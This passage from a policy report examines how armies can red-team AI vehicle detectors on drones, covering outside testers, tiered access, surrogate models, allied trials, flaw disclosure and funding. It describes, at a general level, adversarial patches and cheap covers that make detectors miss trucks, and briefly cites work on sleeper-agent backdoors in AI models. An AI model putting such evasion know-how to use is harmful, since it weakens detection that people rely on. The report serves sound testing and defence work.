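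The National Academies committee wanted red teams to work closely with ordinary testers, and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point has worked in a similar way with Army programme offices. The institute built a platform called PROTECT, which lets developers run simulated attacks against their own models and get a report of the weaknesses. This gives some of a red team's knowledge to the people who can act on it.

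Insiders' main weakness as testers is that even honest ones share the assumptions behind the system. Tramèr and colleagues broke defences whose inventors had published their work and so had good reason to avoid embarrassment. In the drone wargame, the blue team failed to anticipate about half of the red team's attacks. In both cases, the designers had not thought of what their opponents tried, and there was no cover-up.

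Familiarity can affect outsiders too. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A contractor's red team that spends three years in the developer's office may become no more independent than an inside team. The Gujarat results are somewhat encouraging, since better incentives changed the behaviour of auditors who already worked in the trade. But those auditors visited each plant for only about three days a year, far less time than an embedded red team would spend with a developer.

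### Dividing the work

The usual compromise gives routine tests to an internal team and decisive ones to an outside team. This uses both teams well, but it can fail if the insiders decide which tests are decisive. A programme manager under pressure could label every update routine. The army should decide in advance what triggers an outside test. For the truck detector, one might be compulsory before the first operational use, after a change to the camera or model design, before anyone uses the detector to choose targets instead of only watching a road, and whenever there is evidence that an enemy has fooled it.

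Frequent retraining is harder to handle, because if the developer updates the model every week, an outside report may describe a version that has already been replaced. The outside team can test a frozen version and give its successful attacks to the internal team to rerun after every update. If the miss rate under any of those attacks rises by more than an agreed amount, the outside team returns. It should also withhold a few attacks from the internal team to use on that visit.

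The outside team also needs a way to check the internal team's work between major tests. It could repeat a random fifth of the internal tests without warning, as the technical agency did in Gujarat. If an internal team runs ten tests in a year and each has an independent one-in-five chance of being repeated, there is an 89 percent chance that the outsiders will repeat at least one. If the internal team reports that a cover hid the truck in 2 of 20 passes and the outsiders find that it did so in 9 of 20, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 100. Somebody should then find out why the results differ, since the insiders may still have been honest and the light may have changed or the outsiders may have fitted the cover better.

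If outsiders join only at the end, they will find faults when they are most expensive to fix. A few of them can review the threat model and the sensor plan at the start, as long as different people carry out the later attack, so that nobody tests their own advice. If a small army doesn't have enough specialists for two groups, it should probably save its outsiders for the attack and ask another service to review the plan.

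In the United States, the best arrangement for an important detector would have DOT&E or a service's operational test organisation choose and supervise the red team, using money that the buying office doesn't control. The attackers could be a military red team, joined by a few radar or adversarial-patch specialists from a research centre or university. The developer would answer questions and run the routine tests. A referee outside the programme would settle disputes over access and list in the report every part of the system that the red team asked to attack but could not.

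The red team's report should go on the same day to the buying office and to the commander who will use the detector. The developer can check it for factual errors and attach a reply, but should not be able to edit it. If the red team wants to delay the detector and the buying office wants to field it, a senior official above both should decide and sign a short explanation of the decision. That official may reasonably choose to field a detector that a $150 tarpaulin can defeat, because it still finds uncovered trucks, but the troops who rely on it need to know about this weakness.

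## Giving outside teams and allies access

An outside red team can't test a detector unless the army can give it access, and the access rules in the SABER programme exclude many capable people. DARPA requires a SECRET clearance from everyone who attends the exercises. A prime contractor must be able to store secret data before it wins a contract, and Bastian also asks it for at least three managers who are US citizens with SECRET clearances. After the award, the contractor has 90 days to get enough of its team's sites cleared.

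Bastian's solicitation excludes foreign organisations and individuals. A permanent resident of the United States may do some of the research, but may not handle secret material or "controlled unclassified information", which isn't secret but is still restricted by the government. Every SABER test involves at least controlled information, so permanent residents cannot attend. A university that employs permanent residents must keep them away from the classified work.

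Contractors also need DARPA's permission to publish, because Bastian expects the results to reveal how well military systems perform. Neither the solicitation nor the agency's answers to contractors set a deadline for DARPA to decide. This gives doctoral students whose careers depend on publishing good reason to choose another project.

A prospective contractor asked whether it could use a crowd of remote red-teamers, with only a cleared subset taking part in the exercise. DARPA replied that this would be difficult because the red-teaming would be on site. The exercises are planned near Seattle and at West Point, New York.

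Most of these rules are defensible, since the exercises could produce instructions for defeating American vehicles. But DARPA expects contractors to be able to do "a good amount" of the research in unclassified settings between the exercises. People barred from the exercises could therefore still invent attacks if they had something realistic to practise on.

British testers face similar obstacles. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with officials and companies about checking that AI systems work safely. Defence bodies may need cleared staff or "List X" contractors, which the government has approved to hold secret material on their own premises. This narrows the choice of testers. Outside firms often lack the training data and don't know how the armed forces will use the system. Police interviewees, who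 have similar secrecy problems, said they tended to reuse the same few vetted companies.

### Three levels of access

An army can involve more people by dividing the work into levels, each with fewer people and more realistic material than the one before. For the truck detector, the levels might look like this.

| Level | What the outside team gets | Who can take part | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
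| Public | A surrogate detector trained on public aerial pictures | Anyone | Everything |
| Controlled | The camera's real resolution, sample footage, and a detector of the same design trained on less sensitive pictures | Vetted people who accept rules on handling the material | Results that pass a review with a deadline |
| Secret | The real detector on the real drone | A few people with clearances | An approved summary |

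Suppose a student finds that striped covers hide trucks from the public detector. A vetted team can check whether the stripes are still visible at the real camera's resolution. Cleared testers can then try the covers on the road, and the student doesn't need to learn which drone the army uses.

The army can also test outsiders' attacks without bringing the outsiders in. They would send in designs for cleared staff to print and test, much as TrojAI's contestants sent their software to NIST. The army would have to decide how much to tell them afterwards, because every score reveals a little about the secret detector. Reporting once a month, and only whether each design worked, would reveal less but would also give the outsiders less help in improving the next one.

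The UK Ministry of Defence already uses levels of access to choose detectors. Its September 2026 notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, invites suppliers to compete to provide object detection for a drone swarm. In the first stage, which runs until 11 October, suppliers show how their models perform on a set task. Those who reach the second stage work with military users and get increasingly representative data. The third stage is due in early 2027. The competition uses a platform that the ministry's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes as able to assess up to 100 models at once, including for robustness and security. The competition is for companies that build detectors, but the ministry could give red teams access in the same stages.

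An army can't always offer the controlled level of access by sharing the real model and withholding its training pictures. If the pictures are secret, the model may have to be secret too, because an enemy could probe it for information about them.

DARPA says that its government team may supply a surrogate for SABER, but that contractors should be ready to use their own. A common surrogate would be better. If each contractor builds its own and one contractor's attack fails in the field, DARPA won't know whether the attack or the surrogate was poor.

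### What a surrogate can miss

Some attacks that work on a surrogate will fail on the real detector, which wastes the cleared testers' time. It is worse when a surrogate resists an attack that would have worked on the real detector, because nobody will pursue that attack.

Bastian treats the success of laboratory attacks as an upper limit on what an enemy could achieve in the field. That is reasonable for a single attack on a single detector, but the real system could sometimes be easier to fool than a surrogate if it has weaknesses the surrogate lacks, such as a camera that blurs when it overheats.

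To find out how well results carry over, testers need to try the same attacks on both systems, including those that failed on the surrogate. They might try 40, counting an attack as working on a system only if it causes clearly more misses than that system makes with bare trucks.

| | Works on the real detector | Fails on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the surrogate | 9 | 3 |
| Fails on the surrogate | 7 | 21 |

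Nine of the 12 attacks that worked on the surrogate also worked on the real detector, but the surrogate revealed only 56 percent of the 16 attacks that worked on the real one. Testers who carried over only the 12 successes would have found that three in four worked and missed the other seven attacks. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 56 percent figure runs from about 30 to 80 percent. If testers have little time with the real detector, they can try a random half of the 28 attacks that failed on the surrogate and double the number that work to estimate the total for all 28.

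When an attack works on the surrogate but fails on the real system, the testers can look for the reason by changing one thing at a time. They might first run the surrogate on footage from the real camera, then run the real detector on the same footage, and finally fly the drone. If the attack stops working at the first step, the camera is the likely cause. They should repeat a few of these comparisons whenever the developer retrains the real detector, because the surrogate may no longer resemble it.

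If attacks on a public surrogate reliably predict what will fool the real detector, an enemy can download the surrogate and practise on it too. The army should therefore publish only a rough surrogate and keep the close copy at the controlled level. The public can still help discover new kinds of attack, but their success rates against the rough surrogate will be weak evidence of how easily the detector in service can be fooled.

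### Trials among allies

An ally's scientists may have clearances and test ranges that a university lacks. The best public example of allies attacking each other's systems is TORVICE, a trial by AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. It took place at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia from 4 September to 5 October 2023. Savage reports in *AUKUS partners trial autonomous systems in Australia* that Britain supplied two Viking ground vehicles. The United States supplied a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with a self-driving system that the US Army had developed.

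Australian scientists then attacked the vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with navigation and timing, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). The unarmed vehicles, some of which stood in for mobile missile launchers, had to complete their missions and stay connected to their network. *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives route reconnaissance as an example of a mission.

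Having Australians attack British and American vehicles was a good arrangement because the attackers had not built what they were attacking. But the governments published no figures on how many missions failed, and their accounts don't mention patches, decoys or how much the Australians knew about the vehicles' software. A laser that dazzles a camera will make any detector behind it miss things, so that result is better evidence about the camera than about the AI.

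Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official then responsible for trusted AI, said the partners had done "rigorous red teaming" of their AI systems. Her statement mentions both TORVICE and an earlier British trial, and it isn't clear which one she meant.

In other AUKUS trials, the partners have shared more of the AI. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) reported that in the April 2023 trial in Britain, the partners exchanged AI models between their drones and retrained the models in flight. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes a later trial in which a joint team retrained AI and loaded it onto the drones. Dstl (2023) reported that US patrol aircraft had used British algorithms to process their data. By July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence, an Australian aircraft was using jointly developed algorithms to find submarines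 from sounds picked up by all three nations' sonar buoys.

None of these accounts lists what the partners withheld, so the last column of the table shows only what each nation seems to have supplied or kept for itself.

| Trial | What the partners shared | What stayed national |
|---|---|---|
| Drones in Britain, April 2023 | AI models | The drones |
| TORVICE, September–October 2023 | The test range and lessons about resilience | The vehicles, the US self-driving system and the Australian means of attack |
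| Drones at a US-hosted exercise, 2024 | Data, control of the drones and a team to retrain the AI | The drones, and the adoption of the technology afterwards |
| Submarine detection, July 2025 | Algorithms and buoy data | The aircraft |
| Drones in Britain, March 2026 | Mission and sensor data, through a common command hub | The drones |

If three countries use the same algorithm, a flaw in it exposes all three. Suppose a British red team discovers a sound that hides a submarine from the algorithm. Australian crews need to know at once, but the team may have found the sound with a technique that Britain considers secret. The partners should agree before a trial to warn each other which results not to trust, even if they can't explain how they know.

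Export rules have become less of an obstacle. Since September 2024 the United States has let approved organisations in the three AUKUS countries exchange much of their defence technology without individual licences. But SABER still bans foreign participants, so a British company with useful experience of adversarial patches could not join.

### Britain and NATO

DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better* reports that DASA, a government innovation fund, began paying Advai, a small British company, in 2020 to develop attacks on AI and defences against them. Advai then worked with Dstl on printed patches. Its chief executive, David Sully, says a patch can make a drone's AI read a van as a tree or miss a vehicle entirely, and that the company can design patterns with or without access to the model. DASA published no success rates or test conditions, so these remain the company's claims about its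 own product. Advai evidently got a contract and, judging from the work, a way to test its ideas, but the results stayed with the government and the company.

Advai also helped build the Model Arena, so the ministry's platform benefits from a red team's knowledge. But the ministry should make sure that Advai never helps judge one of its own clients.

Britain has a more open route in the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership between government, universities and industry. The government announced it at NATO's Cyber Defence Conference in November 2024, according to LASR (2024). Defence Online puts its initial government funding at £8.22 million and lists Dstl and the intelligence agency GCHQ among the partners. In LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, the Alan Turing Institute offers to work with academics in Britain and "close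 allied nations". The laboratory could run the public level of a testing scheme well, but its public material offers outsiders only research partnerships, not a military detector to attack.

Companies take part in allied field trials as suppliers. Dstl worked with 13 companies and US partners on counter-drone equipment that infantry units tested in Germany and Poland in summer 2025. A red team could join a trial like this at little extra cost, since the soldiers, drones and range are already there.

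NATO's plans are less specific. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide AI testing network, including test centres linked to DIANA, NATO's programme for new technology. The public summary doesn't specify when one member's red team is allowed to attack another member's detector. Karner and colleagues mention NATO AI laboratories as a possible model for shared testing, but the one they cite is part of a centre for strategic communications, whose work is closer to the problem of fake media than to detecting trucks. They also warn that a shared laboratory can become a bottleneck and may test models without the systems around them.

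NATO could start by having each member test the same printed patterns and decoys against its own detector and report only which ones worked. Members would learn which attacks succeed against several detectors without having to share secret models or reveal their software.

### Reporting a flaw

Outside teams should report a serious flaw first to the people who can warn the troops. A commander can tell analysts within hours that the detector may miss trucks under tarpaulins, long before anyone has retrained it. The developer and the buying office need the technical details to fix the flaw. If the detector uses a public model or dataset, the maintainers and other users of that model or dataset may have the same problem.

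Cybersecurity has customs for how long a researcher should wait between reporting a flaw and publishing it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon normally discloses a software flaw 45 days after first telling the maker, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, allows 90 days. These deadlines put pressure on companies that would otherwise ignore the report.

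A fixed publication deadline fits a military detector less well. Retraining may take only weeks, but replacing a camera on every drone could take years, and an enemy may soon get around the repair. The army could instead require a decision after 90 days. An official outside the buying office would either allow publication or give written reasons for refusing and set a new date. This would stop a review from dragging on because nobody wanted to answer.

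Researchers also need to know that they won't be punished for reporting. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that commercial AI companies' terms of service discourage honest testing, because researchers fear lawsuits or losing their accounts. They proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing done in good faith and in line with disclosure rules. They thought companies' own researcher access programs were an inadequate substitute, partly because the company chooses who gets in.

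In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues added proposals for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a way to share each report with everyone the flaw affects. The last proposal is the most useful for detectors, since developers often start from the same public models and a flaw reported to one company may also exist in other companies' products.

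The Pentagon promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules when they report flaws in its publicly accessible systems. A detector on a drone isn't publicly accessible, so this promise is unlikely to cover it. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop companies from suing or relax the laws on secrets and exports.

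Someone who attacks a surrogate on his own computer faces little risk under hacking laws. The greater risk is that an official tries to restrict his result because it turns out to apply to a secret system. The army should promise in advance that teams may publish any work done entirely at the public level. At the other two levels, a contract should protect the team from losing its access or its next contract for reporting embarrassing findings. These protections could not sensibly cover leaking secret material.

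### When the enemy's detector has the same flaw

A red team may find a cover that hides trucks from its own army's detector and, quite possibly, from the enemy's. The government might then prefer to keep the cover secret and use it on its own trucks.

Governments have long faced the same choice with software flaws, which they can disclose or keep secret. The United States decides through a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. Officials from several agencies weigh how useful a flaw would be for spying or military operations against the harm if someone else exploited it. The rules favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, and officials must reconsider the flaws they keep secret each year.

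The danger of keeping a flaw secret became clear that year, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a National Security Agency tool for exploiting one in Microsoft Windows. The agency had used the flaw for more than five years, according to the *Washington Post*. Microsoft had released a repair a month before the leak, but many users hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

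The conflict between fixing a flaw and exploiting it is milder for a detector that only one army uses. Microsoft can't fix a flaw in Windows for Americans without fixing it for everyone else, but an army can quietly retrain its own detector and leave the same flaw in the enemy's. It should always do so, because the chance to exploit a flaw doesn't justify leaving its own troops exposed to it.

Deciding whether to disclose a weakness is harder when other people use the detector too. If the weakness comes from a public model, telling its maintainers would help both civilian users and the enemy. If an ally has the same detector, keeping the weakness secret could get the ally's soldiers killed. Using a vehicle cover that exploits the weakness also risks revealing it, since the enemy may capture a truck and study the cover.

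Secrecy also becomes less valuable with time. Suppose the enemy has a 5 percent chance each month of discovering the trick for himself. The chance that he has found it within a year is

1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup> = 46%

A yearly review would then be too slow. A panel with both the commander who relies on the detector and the people who want to exploit the flaw could review the decision every three months.

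### Whether to publish

The case for secrecy is stronger for AI than for ordinary software. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can fix it, but that this can't be assumed for AI research. Publication does more good where an effective defence exists and is easy to distribute, and more harm where attackers would not have made the discovery themselves. Some patch defences have failed against adaptive attacks, which suggests that flaws in detectors often have no lasting fix. An enemy who reads that a certain pattern works may therefore be able to use it for years.

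Secrecy also hides bad work. Because inventors published descriptions of their defences, outsiders could show that many were weaker than the inventors believed. If only a few cleared people can see a red team's methods, nobody else can point out that it tried the wrong attacks, and another army may buy the same faulty detector. A capable enemy will also do its own research, so secrecy mainly holds back that enemy's less skilled allies and imitators.

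Armies can get many of the benefits of publication without giving away a working attack. They can publish how they ran the test, how they counted successes and which general kinds of attack they tried, but withhold the printed pattern, the detector's threshold and the conditions in which it fails. Before relying on a defence that has worked, they should let outsiders attack a public version of it.

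Publishing the result for the plain tarpaulin may be more dangerous than publishing the one for the computed pattern. In the earlier example, the cheap tarpaulin hid trucks about as well as the pattern did, and an enemy could learn all he needed to use it from one sentence. Officials may still be tempted to classify the pattern and release the tarpaulin result, because only the pattern looks like advanced technology.

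## Whether to fund outside red teams

An army that needs one detector tested can hire an outside red team and pay for it from that detector's budget. A government could also fund a group of outside teams every year, so that they are available whenever a detector needs testing. Supporters of such funding make four claims: skilled testers are scarce, different teams find different flaws, vendors won't pay for tests that may expose flaws in their own products, and skills and test ranges deteriorate between contracts. Some of these claims may be true and others false, and they don't all support the same kind of spending.

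In his 2025 slides for SABER, Bastian listed four gaps that the Pentagon would have to fill before it could red-team AI in the field. Funding outside teams would help fill some of these gaps more than others.

| Gap | What Bastian found missing | What money for outside teams could do |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Adequate techniques and tools | A lot, since developing attacks is what SABER pays its contractors for |
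| Processes | Procedures for combining attacks under field conditions | Some, if military operators take part |
| Places | Ranges for physical, digital and cyber attacks together | Little, unless it also pays for range time |
| People | Guidelines for certifying, accrediting and employing AI red teams | Very little, because the department has to write them |

The last gap concerns rules rather than staffing. Even a well-funded team could not start work if no office had the authority to accredit it. Bastian drew up the list to justify a new programme, so he had a reason to overstate the gaps. SABER has since begun work on the first two.

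### The shortage of testers

The best evidence of a shortage concerns the Pentagon's cyber red teams. Auditors reported in 2020 that these teams "have not met current mission requests and will not meet future requests" without a department-wide plan for staff, training and tools, according to FedScoop's *DOD's red team hackers struggle sharing vulnerabilities with military*. They had found many of the same problems in 2012. In *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components*, the Pentagon's inspector general recommended that the department work out how many teams and staff it needed. The audit's public listing shows that recommendation as open, so it is hard to say how large the shortage is.

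People who can attack a military detector are probably scarce, because few know both radar and machine learning. If only a few dozen people can do the work, a new fund may just move them between employers at higher pay. To increase their number, the fund would have to train people, for example by requiring each contractor to include two beginners on its team.

DeHenre preferred to train people inside the department. She accepted that a military AI red team would at first rely heavily on universities and industry, but wanted the department to lead, task and staff it, because some parts of warfare "should not be outsourced or contracted". She expected officers to learn quickly alongside hired specialists, and selection for the team to become as competitive as for the Air Force Weapons School. Under her plan, funding for outsiders would shrink as the officers improved. But officers change posts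 every few years, so the army would need to keep training replacements.

AI is also changing which skills are scarce. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoW OIG, 2026) describes a developer's model that identified more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities during testing. If such models become widely available, an army may need fewer people to search code for flaws, but it will still need people to fit covers to trucks and work out why the covers failed in the rain.

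### Five teams or one

If one team has a 30 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, there is a 70 percent chance that the flaw survives the test. With *n* independent teams that each have the chance *p* of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Number of teams | Chance that somebody finds the flaw | Added by the last team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 points |
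| 2 | 51% | 21 points |
| 3 | 66% | 15 points |
| 4 | 76% | 10 points |
| 5 | 83% | 7 points |

Five teams all miss the flaw only 17 percent of the time, but the fifth team costs as much as the first and raises the chance of finding the flaw by less than a quarter as much.

These figures depend on the teams being independent. If all five download the same attack software and run it the same way, they will find almost exactly the same flaws as one team would. A less extreme case is more likely. Suppose half of a detector's flaws are ones that each team has a 60 percent chance of finding, and the other half are ones that no team knows how to look for. Each team still finds 30 percent of the flaws on average, but five teams together find only 49 percent, and no number of similar teams will find more than half.

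Hiring more people does not guarantee a wider variety of attacks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises on AI models that generate text or answer questions. Crowds of paid workers or visitors to a live event had little time and mostly tried attacks that were easy to produce. Some participants kept returning to the same kind of harm, and harder attacks may have gone untested. Experts with more time explored other risks in more detail.

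An army that funds more than one red team should choose the second for skills the first lacks. If the first team computes patterns to fool detectors that use cameras, the second might be radar engineers and the third might be soldiers whose job is hiding vehicles. No published experiment seems to have given several teams the same military detector and compared their findings, so nobody knows how much a mix of skills would help in practice.

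Funding more teams is also a poor substitute for funding better ones. Five independent teams that each find 5 percent of the flaws will together find about 23 percent, fewer than one team that finds 30 percent.

### Whether vendors will pay

Vendors pay for some red-teaming. In five of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the company that built the model also ran the test. But a vendor has little reason to buy a test that might lose it a sale, especially if it can't control the report.

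Some vendors can't afford a good test. The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center runs a programme in which outside hackers look for weaknesses in defence contractors' public websites and other online systems. It is free to the companies, most of which are small or medium-sized and poorly equipped to defend themselves, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The programme doesn't test the products they sell, but a small firm that can't pay to secure its website is unlikely to hire a drone, a road and 20 trucks to test a detector.

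The government pays in either case, because a vendor that has to buy a test will add the cost to its price. The claim about vendors is therefore a good argument for having the government choose and pay the testers, but a weaker one for employing them permanently, since the government could hire them separately for each detector.

### What happens between contracts

Funding for outside testers can be unstable, as the Pentagon's best-known programme shows. Hack the Pentagon began in 2016 as a bounty, a scheme that pays people for each valid flaw they report. The office that ran it, the Defense Digital Service, no longer exists. According to DC3's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), DC3 has taken over the bounties and requested money in the budget cycle for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

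SABER may face a similar problem when its 24 months end. DARPA quotes Bastian as hoping SABER will "catalyze" red-teaming across the department. Unless another office takes over the tools and the crew trained to use them, the crew will find other work.

Nobody has measured how fast red-team skills decay, but the risk is probably greater for people who attack military sensors than for ordinary hackers. Someone who has learned to hide a truck from a radar has few other customers if a Pentagon contract ends, whereas a website tester can still practise on banks and shops. Military ranges usually stay open through a funding gap because troops train on them, but the trackers, synchronised cameras and staff who know how to run a matched trial may be lost.

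### Ways to pay

Most of SABER's money goes out in project contracts. Kitware's two-year contract is worth $4 million, and its team includes a second company, SSCI, which has experience with autonomous systems. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), BAE Systems received $3.9 million to develop ways of testing ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year with overheads, Kitware's contract would pay for six or seven people and no equipment. Contracts like these suit a defined job, and the government can decline to renew them if the work is poor, but they do less to keep a team together afterwards.

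A contest lets the government see what teams can do before it commits much money. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for software that finds and repairs flaws in code, more than 40 teams entered the semi-final and seven won $2 million each to continue, according to Arizona State University. The losing teams bore much of their own costs. This saves the sponsor money, but a small radar laboratory may not be able to afford a few months of unpaid work.

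Research grants give people more freedom to look for new kinds of attack, and they can pay for the doctoral students who will later staff red teams. But they may not give researchers access to military footage, and without it a researcher may spend three years on an attack that fails at the real camera's resolution. A grant for this work should include a field trial of the best result.

In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono makes the largest proposal for a standing body. He wants an AI Security Office under the defence and commerce departments, with $250 million for a pilot and no more than 200 full-time staff. About 80 percent of the work would go to outside organisations. Early spending would include 14 awards of $10 million each to attacking and defending teams and three of $15 million each for secure computing, a total of $185 million. He argues that leading AI companies are too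 busy competing, that non-profit laboratories are too small, and that TrojAI addressed the right problem on too small a scale.

Miyazono writes about backdoors in the most capable general-purpose models, so his budget is a poor guide to what truck detectors need. His best precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a red team probed military and civilian networks. The weaknesses it revealed led to a joint task force, the forerunner of US Cyber Command. This suggests the government can run a convincing exercise before it builds the institution.

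The proposed office would also have a built-in conflict of interest. One deputy director would run both the attacking and the defending teams, and the director would certify the models. An office that has spent $10 million on a defence may not want to announce that another of its contractors had broken it. A standing centre for detectors should leave certification to another organisation.

Allies could also pool their money. If five countries each contributed $1 million a year, each would get the results of a $5 million programme. Pooling would suit attacks on public models that all five use. But a country might wait for the others to pay, or object to testing a detector its own industry exports. Allies could reduce both problems by limiting results to paying members and denying members a veto over attacks on shared models. There is no public sign of such a fund for military detectors.

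### What bounties and crowds have found

Hack the Pentagon's first trial, in 2016, cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers. The Department of Defense reported that 1,410 people took part and submitted 1,189 reports, of which 138 described valid flaws not already reported by someone else. The trial therefore cost about $1,090 for each of these flaws. Only about 250 participants submitted anything, according to Ash Carter, then defence secretary, in an account published by the Belfer Center. The department fixed all 138 flaws within little more than a month of the trial's end.

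Carter said that hiring a firm for a similar job would have cost more than $1 million, and U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* repeats the estimate. Nobody hired a firm to test the same websites, so there is no actual cost to compare. A hired firm would also work through the whole site, while bounty hunters look where they expect to find vulnerabilities.

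After the trial, the department set up a permanent programme that lets anyone report a flaw but does not pay for reports. DC3's *Bug Bytes February 2026* (2026) gives the results since then.

| Programme | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon trial, 2016 | 1,410 | 138 valid, unique flaws from 1,189 reports (12%) |
| Unpaid disclosure programme, to February 2026 | 5,607 | 31,835 actionable reports from 58,981 (54%) |

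The two percentages aren't comparable, because "valid and unique" is a stricter standard than "actionable". In each programme, though, staff had to sort through many reports that didn't meet its standard. The Department of Defense noted that such sorting normally takes hundreds of hours. It paid HackerOne, which hosted the trial, to do it.

The savings officials claim for these programmes deserve little weight. DC3 estimated that a 12-month pilot for contractors saved $61 million by finding more than 400 flaws, or about $150,000 a flaw. For 2025, DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026) puts the losses avoided at between $2 million and $97.7 million, based on 128 actionable reports. These figures assume someone would have exploited every flaw once a year. An army could make a detector red team look equally valuable by assuming every weakness it found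 would have let a convoy through.

The Pentagon has also used crowds to test AI. In early 2024 it offered $24,000 in prizes to people who found bias in open-source chatbots, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). In a later trial, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three language models on summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. They found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. A spokesperson quoted by DefenseScoop (2025) said the wider programme was meant to bring in "a wide variety of perspectives and disciplines".

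The 800 findings are only potential faults, and some may not be real. Recruiting people who know the job, such as drone crews and imagery analysts, is still a useful idea. They know which sheds look like trucks and which alarms they stop reading when they are tired, even if they may not know how to compute a pattern that fools a detector.

### What changes with a physical detector

Website bounties work because attempts take little time or money. A hacker can try a thousand things from home in an evening and submit the one that works. Hack the Pentagon received 1,189 reports. Testing that many fairly with a truck might take 30 passes per report, which would take almost five years at 20 passes a day.

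DARPA's 2020 bounty for hacking new, more secure computer processors came closer to the problem of testing physical equipment. Nearly 600 researchers spent more than 13,000 hours on it and achieved ten successful attacks, after which the designers made and verified three fixes. The small number of successes may mean the processors were hard to break, which is what DARPA hoped to learn. A bounty can also hide a lot of unpaid work. At $100 an hour, the researchers' time would have cost about $1.3 million, or about $130,000 for each successful attack.

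Even then, the researchers had "virtual access" to the processors over the internet and didn't handle the equipment (DARPA, 2021). That worked because the attacks were software. A virtual truck can help people develop a camouflage pattern, but it can't show whether the pattern still works after it has been printed cheaply and exposed to mud and wind.

Judging the entries is also harder. A website flaw either lets the hacker in or doesn't, and a second report of the same flaw is usually easy to recognise. If a patterned cover hides a truck on 8 of 20 passes, judges may struggle to tell whether it works better than a plain one. They may also struggle to decide whether stripes 12 centimetres wide count as a different finding from stripes 10 centimetres wide. If the army pays for each success, it will also encourage people to split one idea into several entries.

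The bounty model can still serve as the first stage of a larger test. Software would score outsiders' designs against a public surrogate for the detector, and testers would then try perhaps ten of them at the range. They should choose some of the ten for being unlike the others, because the ten highest-scoring designs may all use the same trick.

### Leaks, weak findings and testing for show

Giving secret material to more teams raises the chance of a leak. If each team has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one of five teams does is 9.6 percent. The fifth team in the earlier table adds 7 percentage points to the chance of finding a flaw and nearly 2 to the chance of a leak. That may be worthwhile for a detector with many unknown weaknesses but not for one that three teams have already examined. Much of the early work can use public material,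 so the army doesn't have to give all five teams the secrets.

Trivial and duplicate findings are a real problem, as they were in the bounties, but the sponsor can control them. It could limit each team to five submissions a month and require evidence that every attack works better than a plain cover in simulation. The limit would also make teams consider which ideas are worth testing.

Permanent funding could make outside teams as dependent on the sponsor as the contractors they were meant to improve on. A fixed three-year term helps, as long as the sponsor can end it early only for bad work or misconduct, and someone else decides whether either has occurred. The sponsor should also give one place to a new team at each renewal so that the outside teams don't gradually become insiders.

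Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming can become "security theater" when companies and regulators treat it as an answer to every risk. All six exercises they studied found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. They argue that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team that does recommend it often lacks the power to block it. No full cost was published for any of the six exercises, so outsiders could not judge whether the money had been well spent.

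The six cases are a small selection from public reports, and all concern generative AI. A decision to release doesn't prove that a test was for show, since the developers proposed or made changes. However, they often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the changes worked. Feffer and colleagues also found that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

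A commander can avoid paying for a red-team exercise that won't affect his decisions by writing down beforehand what he would do if the detector did badly. He might decide that if a cheap cover hides more than half the trucks, analysts will check the road with a second sensor until someone repairs the detector. If he can't think of any result that would change his plans, he should cancel the exercise.

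### Repairs and ordinary tests

The strongest reason to hesitate is that the Pentagon has often failed to act on what its red teams found. The 2020 auditors reported that no organisation was responsible for ensuring that units dealt with the weaknesses cyber red teams had found, according to Nextgov's *DOD's Inconsistent Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities Is a Waste, Pentagon's Watchdog Says* (2020). An undated DoD OIG listing shows four of that audit's recommendations as open. One was for US Southern Command to rank its unrepaired weaknesses by risk and deal with the worst.

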